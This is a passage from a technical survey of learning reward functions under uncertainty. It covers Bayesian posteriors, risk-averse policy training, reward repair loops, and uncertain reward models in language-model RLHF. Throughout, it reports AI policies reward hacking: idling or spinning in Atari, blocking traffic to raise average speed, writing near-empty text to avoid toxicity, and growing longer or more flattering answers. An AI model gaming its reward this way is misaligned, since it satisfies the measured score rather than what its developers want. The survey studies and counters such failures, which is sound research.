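Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, using a second network to estimate how far it had moved. Performance got even worse because the policy could exploit that network too.

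These experiments used one reward function at a time. A posterior might have included some reward functions that penalise spinning, but it couldn't have helped with the hidden food, because no reward function in the sample could have depended on that food.

A good policy doesn't prove that the reward function is good either. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) added a second goal to a small grid and found that a learned reward gave badly distorted values but still trained a good policy there. In a world with an object that destroys goals, the same reward would lead the agent to that object, and its true return would be zero. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) describe how a reward function learned alongside a policy can work well for that policy but fail to train a new one from scratch. They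 recommend training a new policy as a routine test of learned rewards.

### Breaking the misleading correlations

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with deliberately misleading clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Calm water predicts success because good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of the training worlds but not in the test worlds.

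The IMPEC method resembles the correction procedure for Atari, except that the algorithm chooses the runs. It keeps a distribution over the weights of a neural network and picks the run whose place in the ranking would give the most information about those weights. A person then makes comparisons until the algorithm has found that place, and the algorithm derives labels for the new run against every run already in the ranking.

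In a task with a row of lava to cross, IMPEC's policies had an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning and 13.3 for a method that picks single pairs by information gain. The methods differed mainly in how often a training run settled on the wrong goal. All of them did badly at finding the right door. The statistical evidence is modest because each method had only five training runs per task. Chen and colleagues also kept label noise low, which matters because one wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place and produce many wrong labels at once.

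More rankings won't separate two features that always occur together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore add a short reason to each preference label. In their example, a robot should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the labels fit a preference for either size or red. Adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" makes clear that the preference is for size.

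The method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space of learned features. It splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder, and training requires the first part to explain the label. In the stricter version, the remainder should be the same for both runs.

In the toy game, suppose the person ranks the active run above the idle one "because it hit more targets". The remainder is then the survival reward, which is 10b for the active run and 100b for the idle one, where b is the reward per 100 steps. The rule requires these to be equal, so b must be zero. The active policy then scores 10 and the reckless one 8, which is the right order. But the rule sets b to zero even if the person does value survival. ReCouPLe has a looser version for such cases, which requires only that the stated reason matter more than the remainder.

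Hwang and colleagues report that their method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as methods trained without this split when they swapped the colours at test time, and that its policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

### Training for the bad cases too

None of these methods tells a policy what to do about the uncertainty that remains. Training on the posterior mean ignores it, because the mean score is just the score under the average reward function. Brown and colleagues proposed training for the tail average as well, in the method they call BROIL. It looks for the policy that maximises

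λ × (mean of ψ) + (1 − λ) × (tail average of ψ)

Here ψ is the policy's performance under a reward function drawn from the posterior, and the user chooses λ between 0 and 1. The objective ranges from the average over only the worst cases (the tail average) at λ = 0 to the overall mean at λ = 1. In the toy game before the correction, the active policy had a mean score of 12 and a lowest score of 6, and the idle policy had a mean of 20 and a lowest score of −40. If we use the lowest score as the tail average, the objective is 6 + 6λ for the active policy and −40 + 60λ for the idle one. The active policy has the higher objective when λ is below about 0.85.

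For small worlds with known dynamics, BROIL finds the best policy exactly by *linear programming*, a standard technique for maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Let u(s,a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The policy's return under any reward function is the sum of R(s,a)u(s,a), which is linear in u. The numbers must describe behaviour that is possible, so for every state s,

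Σ_a u(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′,a) u(s′,a)

The left side counts the visits to s, and the right side adds the chance of starting there to the arrivals from other states. With N sampled reward functions and a tail of 5%, the program is

maximise λ × (1/N) Σ_i ψ_i + (1 − λ) × ( σ − (1/(0.05N)) Σ_i (σ − ψ_i)₊ )

over σ and all non-negative u that satisfy the constraint. The shortfalls (σ − ψ_i)₊ aren't linear, but the program can replace each with an extra variable that must be at least zero and at least σ − ψ_i. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability u(s,a) divided by the sum of u(s,b) over all actions b. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

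One example is a factory that can replace a machine's parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but it has a small chance of being very expensive, and the possible cost grows as the machine ages. At λ = 1, the policy never replaces any parts. At λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that.

### Two versions of caution

The performance ψ can be the policy's return, or its return minus the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues call the second version *baseline regret*, and using it can lead to the opposite behaviour from using return alone.

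They showed this on a grid of white and red squares. A single demonstration stays on white and heads for the exit, which suggests that red is worse than white but not how much worse. It also doesn't show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. With λ = 0, the policy trained on return takes a shortcut through one red square, because white squares probably have negative reward too, which adds up over a long detour. The policy trained on baseline regret avoids red entirely. The demonstrator never stepped on red, so if red has a very low reward, any policy that crosses it would do far worse than the demonstrator.

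Neither policy is wrong. If the demonstrator is competent, doing at least as well is a sensible goal. The idle Atari policy would be a poor baseline because a policy can beat it and still be useless.

### Extending BROIL to larger tasks

The linear program needs a list of states and the probability of every transition. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduces PG-BROIL, which needs neither. PG-BROIL trains a policy by *policy gradient*, which runs the policy several times and then makes the actions that led to good results more likely.

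At each step, the computer scores the new runs under every sampled reward function and finds the σ that marks the edge of the tail. It then weights each reward function by its posterior probability times

λ + (1 − λ)/0.05 if the policy's return is at or below σ, and λ otherwise.

With λ = 0.5, a reward function in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. As the policy improves under the reward functions in the tail, other reward functions replace them there. The method needs more scoring than ordinary training, but the same amount of play.

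Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX to infer the posteriors for three tests. In one of them, TrashBot, a robot should collect litter on a white area and stay off the grey border. Three ranked pairs left it unclear whether the person cared about the litter or about being on white. A policy trained with PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per run, against 1.6 for a policy trained on the posterior mean. The mean reward function gave about as much weight to being on white as to picking up litter, so a policy could do well by staying put. Some of the sampled functions penalised being on white, so the robot had to collect litter to score well under those.

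In the second test, an arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that none of the demonstrations had entered. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per run in that region, and the policy trained on the mean reward spent 13.5. Both spent about 100 steps on the target. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it received, while none of the five other methods had a margin above 1.7.

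In these tests, caution improved performance under the true reward as well as in the worst cases. But the reward functions used only two or three hand-built binary features, so the true reward was probably somewhere in the posterior. Javed and colleagues also reported the results for the best λ, which was 0.8 in TrashBot and 0.3 in Boxing. A user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ that way. Training became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both the mean and the tail average.

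Training on Atari with learned features has two further problems. First, the worst 5% of the sample may contain only about four independent reward functions, so a policy could learn to score well under those four and still do badly under others that are just as plausible. Second, focusing on the worst 5% doesn't help when nearly the whole posterior is wrong. In Seaquest before the correction, even the lower bound ranked idling first, so cautious training would probably have produced idling too. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

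### The price of caution

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measured how much return cautious training loses when the true reward is known. On its 100 random grids, the experimenters trained one policy to maximize return under the posterior mean and another to maximize average return over the worst 10% of reward functions. They did this with the accurate but slow ValueWalk posterior and with the faster approximations QVIRL and AVRIL. The table gives each policy's return under the true reward and under the ValueWalk posterior, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward.

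| Policy | True return | Posterior mean | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, trained for the mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, trained for the tail | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, trained for the mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, trained for the tail | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, trained for the mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, trained for the tail | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
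| Best policy under the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

The best policy has a lower posterior mean than any of the ValueWalk and QVIRL policies, and its tail average is barely above a random policy's −17.1. Anyone choosing between these policies by posterior score would reject it. The expert's demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, so the posterior allowed for negative rewards on many of the others. The best policy scores poorly because it crosses those squares freely, although they are in fact safe.

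Most of the gap between 75 and 100 comes from not knowing the reward rather than from caution, since the policy trained for the mean had the same gap. With the accurate posterior, training for the tail lowered the posterior mean by 4.4 points, with no measurable loss in true return. With QVIRL's posterior, it lowered the posterior mean by 16.8 points and true return by about 4, and improved the tail by only 0.7, probably because QVIRL's tail is less accurate. Training for the tail helped most with AVRIL, where the policy trained for the mean was worse than random and the one trained for the tail was clearly better.

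The first row also shows how optimising a score leads to overestimates, with a posterior mean of 112.1 but a true return of 75.4. Part of this gap may come from the scaling, because the experimenters divided by each grid's true range of returns, which inflates the posterior's figures on grids where that range was small.

### How many corrections would be enough?

Besides using caution to limit the damage from uncertainty, a developer can reduce the uncertainty by collecting more feedback. They could train a policy, watch it, rank its behaviour, sample from the posterior again and train another, hoping that the surprises eventually stop. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on the number of surprises.

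In their setting, an agent faces a sequence of tasks, which an adversary may choose. One part of the reward, such as parking the car, is known and specific to the task. The other part, such as courtesy to other drivers, comes from the human and stays the same across tasks. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's loss is more than ε, the human is surprised and demonstrates the best behaviour.

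The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward function still possible, and acts as if the one at the centre were true. A surprise shows that the centre is wrong, and the demonstration rules out at least the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of a cut through the centre. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d features, each surprise multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d+1))). A small region around the true reward always survives, so the volume can't shrink forever, and the number of surprises is at most

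2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

The unknown part of the return lies between −1 and 1 here. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 48 surprises for two features and about 48,000 for the 64 features of Bayesian REX. In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than a multiple of d log(1/ε), where d is the number of features. This is far below the limit but still grows with d. If the agent can design its own tasks, a multiple of log(1/ε) demonstrations is enough for any number of states, because each demonstration can test the reward of every state at once.

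The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the agent knows how the world works, and that the human notices every loss above ε and then demonstrates optimal behaviour. If a feature is missing, there may be no bound. Amin and colleagues also give a version in which the human watches single runs and checks each action, but its bound still grows with 1/ε².

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem limits only the number of surprises. The last one could come after years of good behaviour, and any of them could be a disaster. A long period without surprises doesn't show that the agent has found the true reward, since the tasks may all have been similar.

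### Repair in practice

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested a loop of this kind. Its method, PBRR, starts from a hand-written reward function. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, compares its runs with those of a fixed reference policy, and uses the resulting labels to fit a correction to the reward. When the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, PBRR tries to lower the reward of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one, because errors in hand-written rewards usually make them too high.

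The experiments used four simulated problems: pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid where the agent waters tomatoes. A program using the true reward supplied the labels. The original traffic reward, for example, was the average speed of the cars, and the policy trained on it blocked the slip road so that no cars could join. In all four problems, policies trained on the repaired rewards did better than the reference policy, and PBRR matched or beat every other feedback method tested.

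One competing method also repaired the hand-written reward, but chose for labelling the pairs on which its predictions were most uncertain. It needed more labels than PBRR in every problem except traffic, even when it used PBRR's way of fitting the correction. This supports showing people the behaviour that the current reward function rates most highly, even when the uncertainty about that rating is low.

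Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The previous round already compared the two, and the repaired reward agrees with the labels from that comparison. If the trained policy is best under that reward, the reference can't have been preferred in the labels. The proof requires error-free labels on every pair of runs that the two policies can produce, and it doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing.

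The repaired rewards were also used to train new policies from scratch, which is the test McKinney and colleagues recommend. In the insulin problem, however, performance eventually fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The extra training let the policy find errors in the reward that no round of feedback had covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies only as long as the policies used in the repair were trained.

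### Searching for failures in advance

In all these loops, a policy has to misbehave before anyone can correct it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, look for bad behaviour before running the policy. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses the model to construct imaginary runs and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It constructs four kinds of run:

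- runs on which several reward networks disagree most
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of danger
- runs as different as possible from those already labelled.

In Seaquest, a search for the highest predicted reward would probably have found idling before anyone thought to test it, but a search for the highest information gain could have missed it.

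Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task with a trap. During training, the agent started far from the trap and rarely came near it, but in the test it started right beside the trap. Methods that learned only from runs in the training world did not learn about the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. However, the users were simulated, and in this task ReQueST could query them about any position on the map, whether or not the agent could reach it.

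The search has to balance usefulness against realism. Impossible runs were essential in the navigation task, but in a car-racing game the method worked best when every imagined run obeyed the learned model. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may find strange images hard to judge. They trained the model on random actions, which can lead into the states the method is meant to avoid, so they suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

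## Uncertain rewards for language models

Developers of language models also learn rewards from comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose between two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually itself a large language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Training a language model on a learned reward can fail in the same way as training a robot on one. The scores keep rising, but the answers become longer or more flattering without getting better.

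### One answer as one action

The prompt x is the state and the whole answer y is the action. The episode ends after that one action, so there is no sum over time steps. Unlike an idle Atari run, an answer doesn't automatically earn more reward by going on longer, but the reward function can still favor longer answers through its features.

Let φ(x,y) be the features that the network computes just before its last layer. If we freeze the rest of the network, the reward is R(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where θ holds the last layer's weights, and

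P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·(φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂))))

This is the likelihood from Bayesian REX, with an answer's features in place of a game's feature counts. The expected reward of a whole language model π, averaged over prompts and over the answers it might write, is

V(π,θ) = θ·E[φ(x,y)] = θ·Φ(π)

The same matrix multiplication used on Atari therefore turns a sample of weight vectors into a distribution of scores for a language model, although there may be thousands of features instead of 64.

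For language models, people compare answers to the same prompt, so adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x doesn't change the comparisons. The labels therefore can't determine whether answers about cooking get higher rewards than answers about law, and a model's absolute score depends partly on the prior. If two models answer the same prompts, c(x) cancels from the difference θ·(Φ(π₁) − Φ(π₂)), so comparing a language model with a baseline is safer than scoring it alone.

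### Recovering a reward from two models' answers

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use this model to infer what objective a language model has learned. They took a baseline model and trained it to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the two models' answers:

1. Give both models the same prompts and let each write a continuation of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).
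2. Label the trained model's continuation as the preferred one in every pair.
3. Average the network's internal features over each continuation, and keep the network frozen.
4. Start from a Gaussian prior centred on zero for every weight.
5. Split the pairs into five equal rounds. Fit a Gaussian posterior to the first round by variational inference, use it as the prior for the second round, and so on.
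6. Train the baseline model on the mean reward from a given round, and compare the result with training on the classifier itself.

With the reward from the first round, the last step produced reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by writing almost nothing, for example "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent and relevant text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the classifier's reward.

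Bou and colleagues measure the width of the posterior by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. They use a Gaussian in which the weights are independent, so the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. The table compares one round with five sequential rounds for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
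| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Pairs predicted correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Non-toxic text scored above toxic text | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Calibration error on pairs | 0.0448 | 0.0425 |

### A narrower posterior can still be wrong

The fall from −196 to −897 means that the volume of the region of plausible weights shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵². But Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 internal features, and spread over that many weights, the change reduces the standard deviation of a typical weight by about 16%. The five-round posterior predicted slightly fewer pairs correctly, though it was better at telling toxic from non-toxic texts.

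It isn't clear why the rounds made a difference at all. In exact Bayesian inference,

P(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₂ | θ) × P(D₁ | θ) × P(θ)

so using the data in two rounds gives the same posterior as using them all at once. Either the single round had less data, which the paper doesn't specify, or the variational approximation gave different answers for the same data. In neither case does the comparison show that updating in rounds is better than one well-fitted update on all the pairs.

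Nor does narrowing show that the labels are informative. The Laplace approximation makes this easy to see. With β = 1, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here the sum runs over all pairs, d is the difference in features, p is the predicted probability of the label, and λ is one over the prior variance. The labels affect H only through p. If the labels were fair coin flips, the predictions would stay near 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, and the posterior would narrow faster than with informative labels.

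Treating the weights as independent can also make the posterior too narrow in the directions that matter most. Suppose two features rise by the same amount in every pair, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. The data constrain only the sum of the two weights, so their difference keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. If the pairs add 100 to every entry of H, the best approximation with independent weights gives the difference a standard deviation of only 0.14. If a model learned to raise one feature and lower the other by the same amount, this approximation would give the change in its score a tenth of the correct standard deviation.

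The better behaviour after round two is evidence that the reward had improved. But training used only the posterior mean, so the width of the posterior had no direct effect on that behaviour. More data probably gave a better mean reward function, and a user could not have worked out from the log-determinant how many rounds were enough.

### What the variance detects

The variance of an answer's reward is φᵀΣφ, where φ is the answer's feature vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and the answer's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. Much of this correlation comes from the formula. Before any training, Σ is the same in every direction, so the variance is proportional to the squared length of φ. They standardised the features to average zero,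 so an unusual answer tends to have a long φ. The correlation shows that the variance is higher for unusual answers, but not that the reward is less accurate for them.

In a more useful test, some of the prompts had irrelevant keywords inserted. The variance separated texts with the keywords from texts without them with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58. In this test, the posterior provided a warning that a point estimate would have missed.

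No people judged the answers in the main experiments. The preferred continuations came from a model that had trained on a classifier, and the experimenters used the same classifier to check the result. In a second test, which used prompts from a helpfulness data set and another reward model in place of the classifier, the inferred reward predicted about 73% of pairs correctly. The features stayed frozen throughout, so if they had failed to distinguish a useful answer from an empty one, more rounds would not have helped.

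The rounds also differ from the correction that Brown and colleagues made on Atari. Each round added pairs from the same two models, and none included the fragments that the hacking policy had written. Repeating the Atari procedure would mean ranking those fragments below ordinary continuations, which corrects a known error directly. More ordinary pairs correct the error only if they happen to change the same weights, as they apparently did here.

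### Ensembles that share their mistakes

Early work on uncertain rewards for language models mostly used ensembles of reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled answers. They did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. Reward hacking still occurred because all the members made similar errors.

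Suppose each of K reward models overrates a certain kind of answer by a shared error b plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The error of their average is then b plus a random part with standard deviation s/√K. If b = 1 and s = 1, that standard deviation shrinks from 0.45 with five models to 0.1 with a hundred, but b stays at 1. Using the lowest score instead of the average doesn't remove b either. If the models disagree equally about every answer, it lowers all the scores by about the same amount, so the ranking mistakes caused by b remain.

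*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for policies. As an ensemble of reward models with a shared bias grows, the trained policy converges to the policy for the biased average reward. If the reward models are unbiased, it converges to the policy for the true reward.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used a posterior instead of an ensemble. They fine-tuned the reward model with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to them, and then applied a Laplace approximation to those matrices. The uncertainty was higher for text further from the training data. Accounting for this uncertainty reduced over-optimisation in *best-of-N sampling*, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *Bayesian Preference Learning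 for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) extends the idea by inferring a posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations supplied with the prompt.

### Turning disagreement into a lower score

Once we have several scores for an answer, we need a rule for combining them. Common rules are to take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

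RLHF normally maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a coefficient η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. (Most papers write β for this coefficient, but β already stands for confidence in the labels.) Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can make an answer's reward distribution worse, but pays η times the divergence from the original distribution. The adversary's best choice gives a cautious reward of

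−η ln E[exp(−r/η)]

where the average is over the plausible rewards r for that answer. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2η). For very large η it becomes the mean, and as η approaches zero it becomes the lowest plausible reward.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean score is then 1.2.

| η | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2η) |
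|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

With strong caution, subtracting the variance gives a score far below −2, even though no model's score for the answer was below −2. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five members and normally distributed scores, its relative error is √(2/4), or 71%, and reducing this to 10% would require 201 members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when η is small.

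The paper is purely theoretical, and it notes that the cautious score is only as good as the distribution used to compute it. It uses the same η to keep the model near its reference and to set the level of caution, but acknowledges that the two values need not be equal.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that a policy chosen with the most likely reward function can fail in cases where one chosen with a pessimistic reward estimate performs close to the best achievable. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well enough, but a reward-hacking policy tends to leave the range they cover.

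### How well calibrated are the estimates?

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. For example, when it predicts preferences with 80% probability, it should be correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure sorts the predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between the predicted and observed shares. If the model is correct on 70% of the pairs in the 80% bin, that bin has an error of 0.10.

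*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods by this measure: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of frozen features, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout, and a *Bayesian linear head*, which is the frozen-feature model with a Laplace approximation. The underlying language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and the main training set had about 62,000 pairs.

The calibration error mostly stayed below 0.10. On a combined score that favours confident correct predictions over confident mistakes, the Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with frozen features did much better when the starting model had already learned to predict preferences from a large data set.

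RewardUQ also tests the upper and lower bounds that each method puts on a preference probability. The error of a lower bound is the amount by which it exceeds the observed share. This error was mostly below 0.04, and below 0.01 for the two models in the main results. But low errors don't show that the intervals have the right width, because a lower bound of zero for every pair has no error, and neither does an interval of zero width around a perfectly calibrated prediction.

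The width of the Bayesian linear head's interval depends on some rather arbitrary choices. RewardUQ leaves the factors p(1 − p) out of H to save computation. These factors are never more than 1/4, so where data are plentiful, the computed standard deviations are at most about half as large as they should be. The interval also extends only half a standard deviation to each side, compared with two standard deviations for dropout and the ensemble of small networks.

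In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) also apply a Laplace approximation to the last layer, but use it to choose which answers to compare. They describe the uncertainty as calibrated but report only accuracy. With 1,400 labelled pairs and a model of 70 million parameters, the reward model predicted 59.7% of test preferences, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. Another reward model provided the preference labels in place of human raters.

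It is hard to tell how much the uncertainty contributed to this gain. A setting α controls whether the second answer in each pair is the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain (α = 0) or a strong competitor (α = 1). These extremes gave 59.6% and 59.3%, respectively. In a single larger run with 3,500 pairs, the strong-competitor setting did best at 63.5%, compared with 58.7% for the most uncertain comparisons and 54.9% for random pairs.

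### Allowing for unreliable raters

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) accounts for differences between raters, which the other methods ignore. It replaces the fixed β with a number that depends on the rater's characteristics, such as age, education and experience with language models. A rater with a β near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a negative β tends to choose the worse answer. The method alternates between estimating the reward weights and the rater weights, and its intervals for the rewards account for uncertainty about both.

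Liu and colleagues checked the 95% intervals in simulations with three reward weights and two rater weights. For the rewards of individual answers, coverage was between 92% and 94% with 200 comparisons and about 95% with 600. The simulated raters followed the assumed model exactly, so this test can't show how coverage changes when real people deviate from it.

They then applied the method to judgements by 1,500 people from 75 countries on 42,306 pairs of answers, using 2,048 reward features. These were real human preferences, unlike the labels in the audit. But nobody knows the true rewards, so the coverage of the intervals is unknown. The theory behind the intervals assumes a fixed number of weights and an ever-growing number of pairs, but the training set had only about 17 pairs per weight.

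### Choosing among sampled answers

Liu and colleagues used their intervals for best-of-N sampling. The ordinary method picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, and the pessimistic version picks the one with the highest lower bound:

lower bound = θ̂·φ(x,y) − 1.96 √(φ(x,y)ᵀΣφ(x,y))

Here θ̂ is the estimate of the weights, and 1.96 gives a 95% interval. The language model generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the chosen answers. The table shows the scores for different numbers of candidate answers.

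| Candidates per prompt | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated reward | 253.0 | 294.7 | 276.2 | 258.9 | 244.3 |
| Highest lower bound | 254.7 | 299.8 | 281.9 | 261.6 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic version did better in every column, but by only about 1% to 2%. Liu and colleagues also tried three variants of best-of-N that penalise unusual or short answers. Across all four versions of best-of-N, pessimism gave better results in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same prompts and overlapping sets of answers.

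Pessimism didn't prevent over-optimisation. Choosing answers by the lower bound gave slightly better results at each number of candidates, but going from 40 candidates to 128 still lowered the grade by 17% with either method.

One possible reason is that the uncertainty hardly varied between answers. Liu and colleagues report two intervals for the difference in reward between two models' answers, one for a film review and one for a cocktail recipe. Though the prompts are very different, the intervals are almost equally wide, at 2.321 and 2.324. If the method subtracts nearly the same amount from every answer, choosing by the lower bound will usually give the same answer as choosing by the estimate. Two examples are too few to settle this, but anyone using such a bound can check how much the standard deviations differ among the candidate answers.

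### From single answers to a whole model

A developer deciding whether to release a language model needs to know how good its answers are on average, not just which answer to pick for one prompt. With a Gaussian posterior that has mean μ and covariance Σ, the model's expected reward is also normally distributed, and its 5% lower bound is

μ·Φ(π) − 1.645 √(Φ(π)ᵀΣΦ(π))

This generally differs from the average of the lower bounds for single answers. Suppose two models write equally accurate answers, and each answer earns a reward of 1 for its content. Model A's answers are all longer than usual, while half of model B's are longer and half are shorter by the same amount. The extra length adds θ_L to an answer's reward, and the missing length subtracts θ_L. The posterior for θ_L has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

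| Score over 1,000 prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Average of single-answer 5% bounds | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 5% bound if errors were independent | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Correct 5% bound | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The reward for each answer from either model has a standard deviation of 0.5. Model B's errors cancel because, whatever length is worth, its long answers gain as much as its short ones lose. Model A's errors all go in the same direction. If the true value of length is −0.4, each of its 1,000 answers is worth 0.6 instead of the predicted 1.2, and a million more prompts would give the same average. Only the correct bound ranks model B first.

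The same problem arises when the errors are only partly shared. If every answer's reward has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over n prompts is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 1,000 prompts and no correlation between their rewards, the standard deviation of the average reward is 0.03σ, where σ is the standard deviation for a single prompt. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.32σ, about ten times as large, and adding more prompts would barely reduce it. Some correlation is almost inevitable because the same reward model scores all the answers.

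Cautious scores for single answers, including the formula from Hahami and colleagues, don't require the same reward function for every answer. The adversary can treat length as bad when scoring a long answer and good when scoring a short one, although no single reward function has both properties. The average of these scores is therefore often too pessimistic about the whole model, and it can rank two models incorrectly.

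Ignoring the shared weights also distorts comparisons between models. Liu and colleagues compared two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. For each prompt, they calculated an interval for the difference in reward and counted a tie if the interval included zero. With ties counted as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, so it won on only six more prompts than it lost.

To get these intervals, they added the variances of the two answers' rewards, on the grounds that different models had written the answers independently. But the errors in the two rewards come from the same estimated weights, so the correct variance is dᵀΣd, where d is the difference between the answers' features. If the answers have nearly the same features, this is close to zero, while the sum is about twice the variance of one answer's reward. Some of the ties may therefore occur only because the intervals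 are too wide. For the overall comparison, a single interval for θ·(Φ(Zephyr) − Φ(Dolly)) would be better.

None of the methods described so far calculates a lower bound on a whole language model's expected reward. Other work may have done so, since the bound is simple to calculate from a posterior. Two other papers come close to calculating one.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a language model to maximise its improvement over a reference model under the least favourable plausible reward function:

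maximise over π the minimum over R of ( V(π,R) − V(π_ref,R) )

The same reward function has to apply to every prompt, so errors shared across prompts are fully counted. If the true reward function is among the plausible ones, the smallest improvement across them is a lower bound on the real improvement. The paper uses this minimum as a training objective. It also proves that the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly with d²/ε², where d is the number of features. Using 2,048 features instead of 64 would therefore require about a thousand times as many comparisons.

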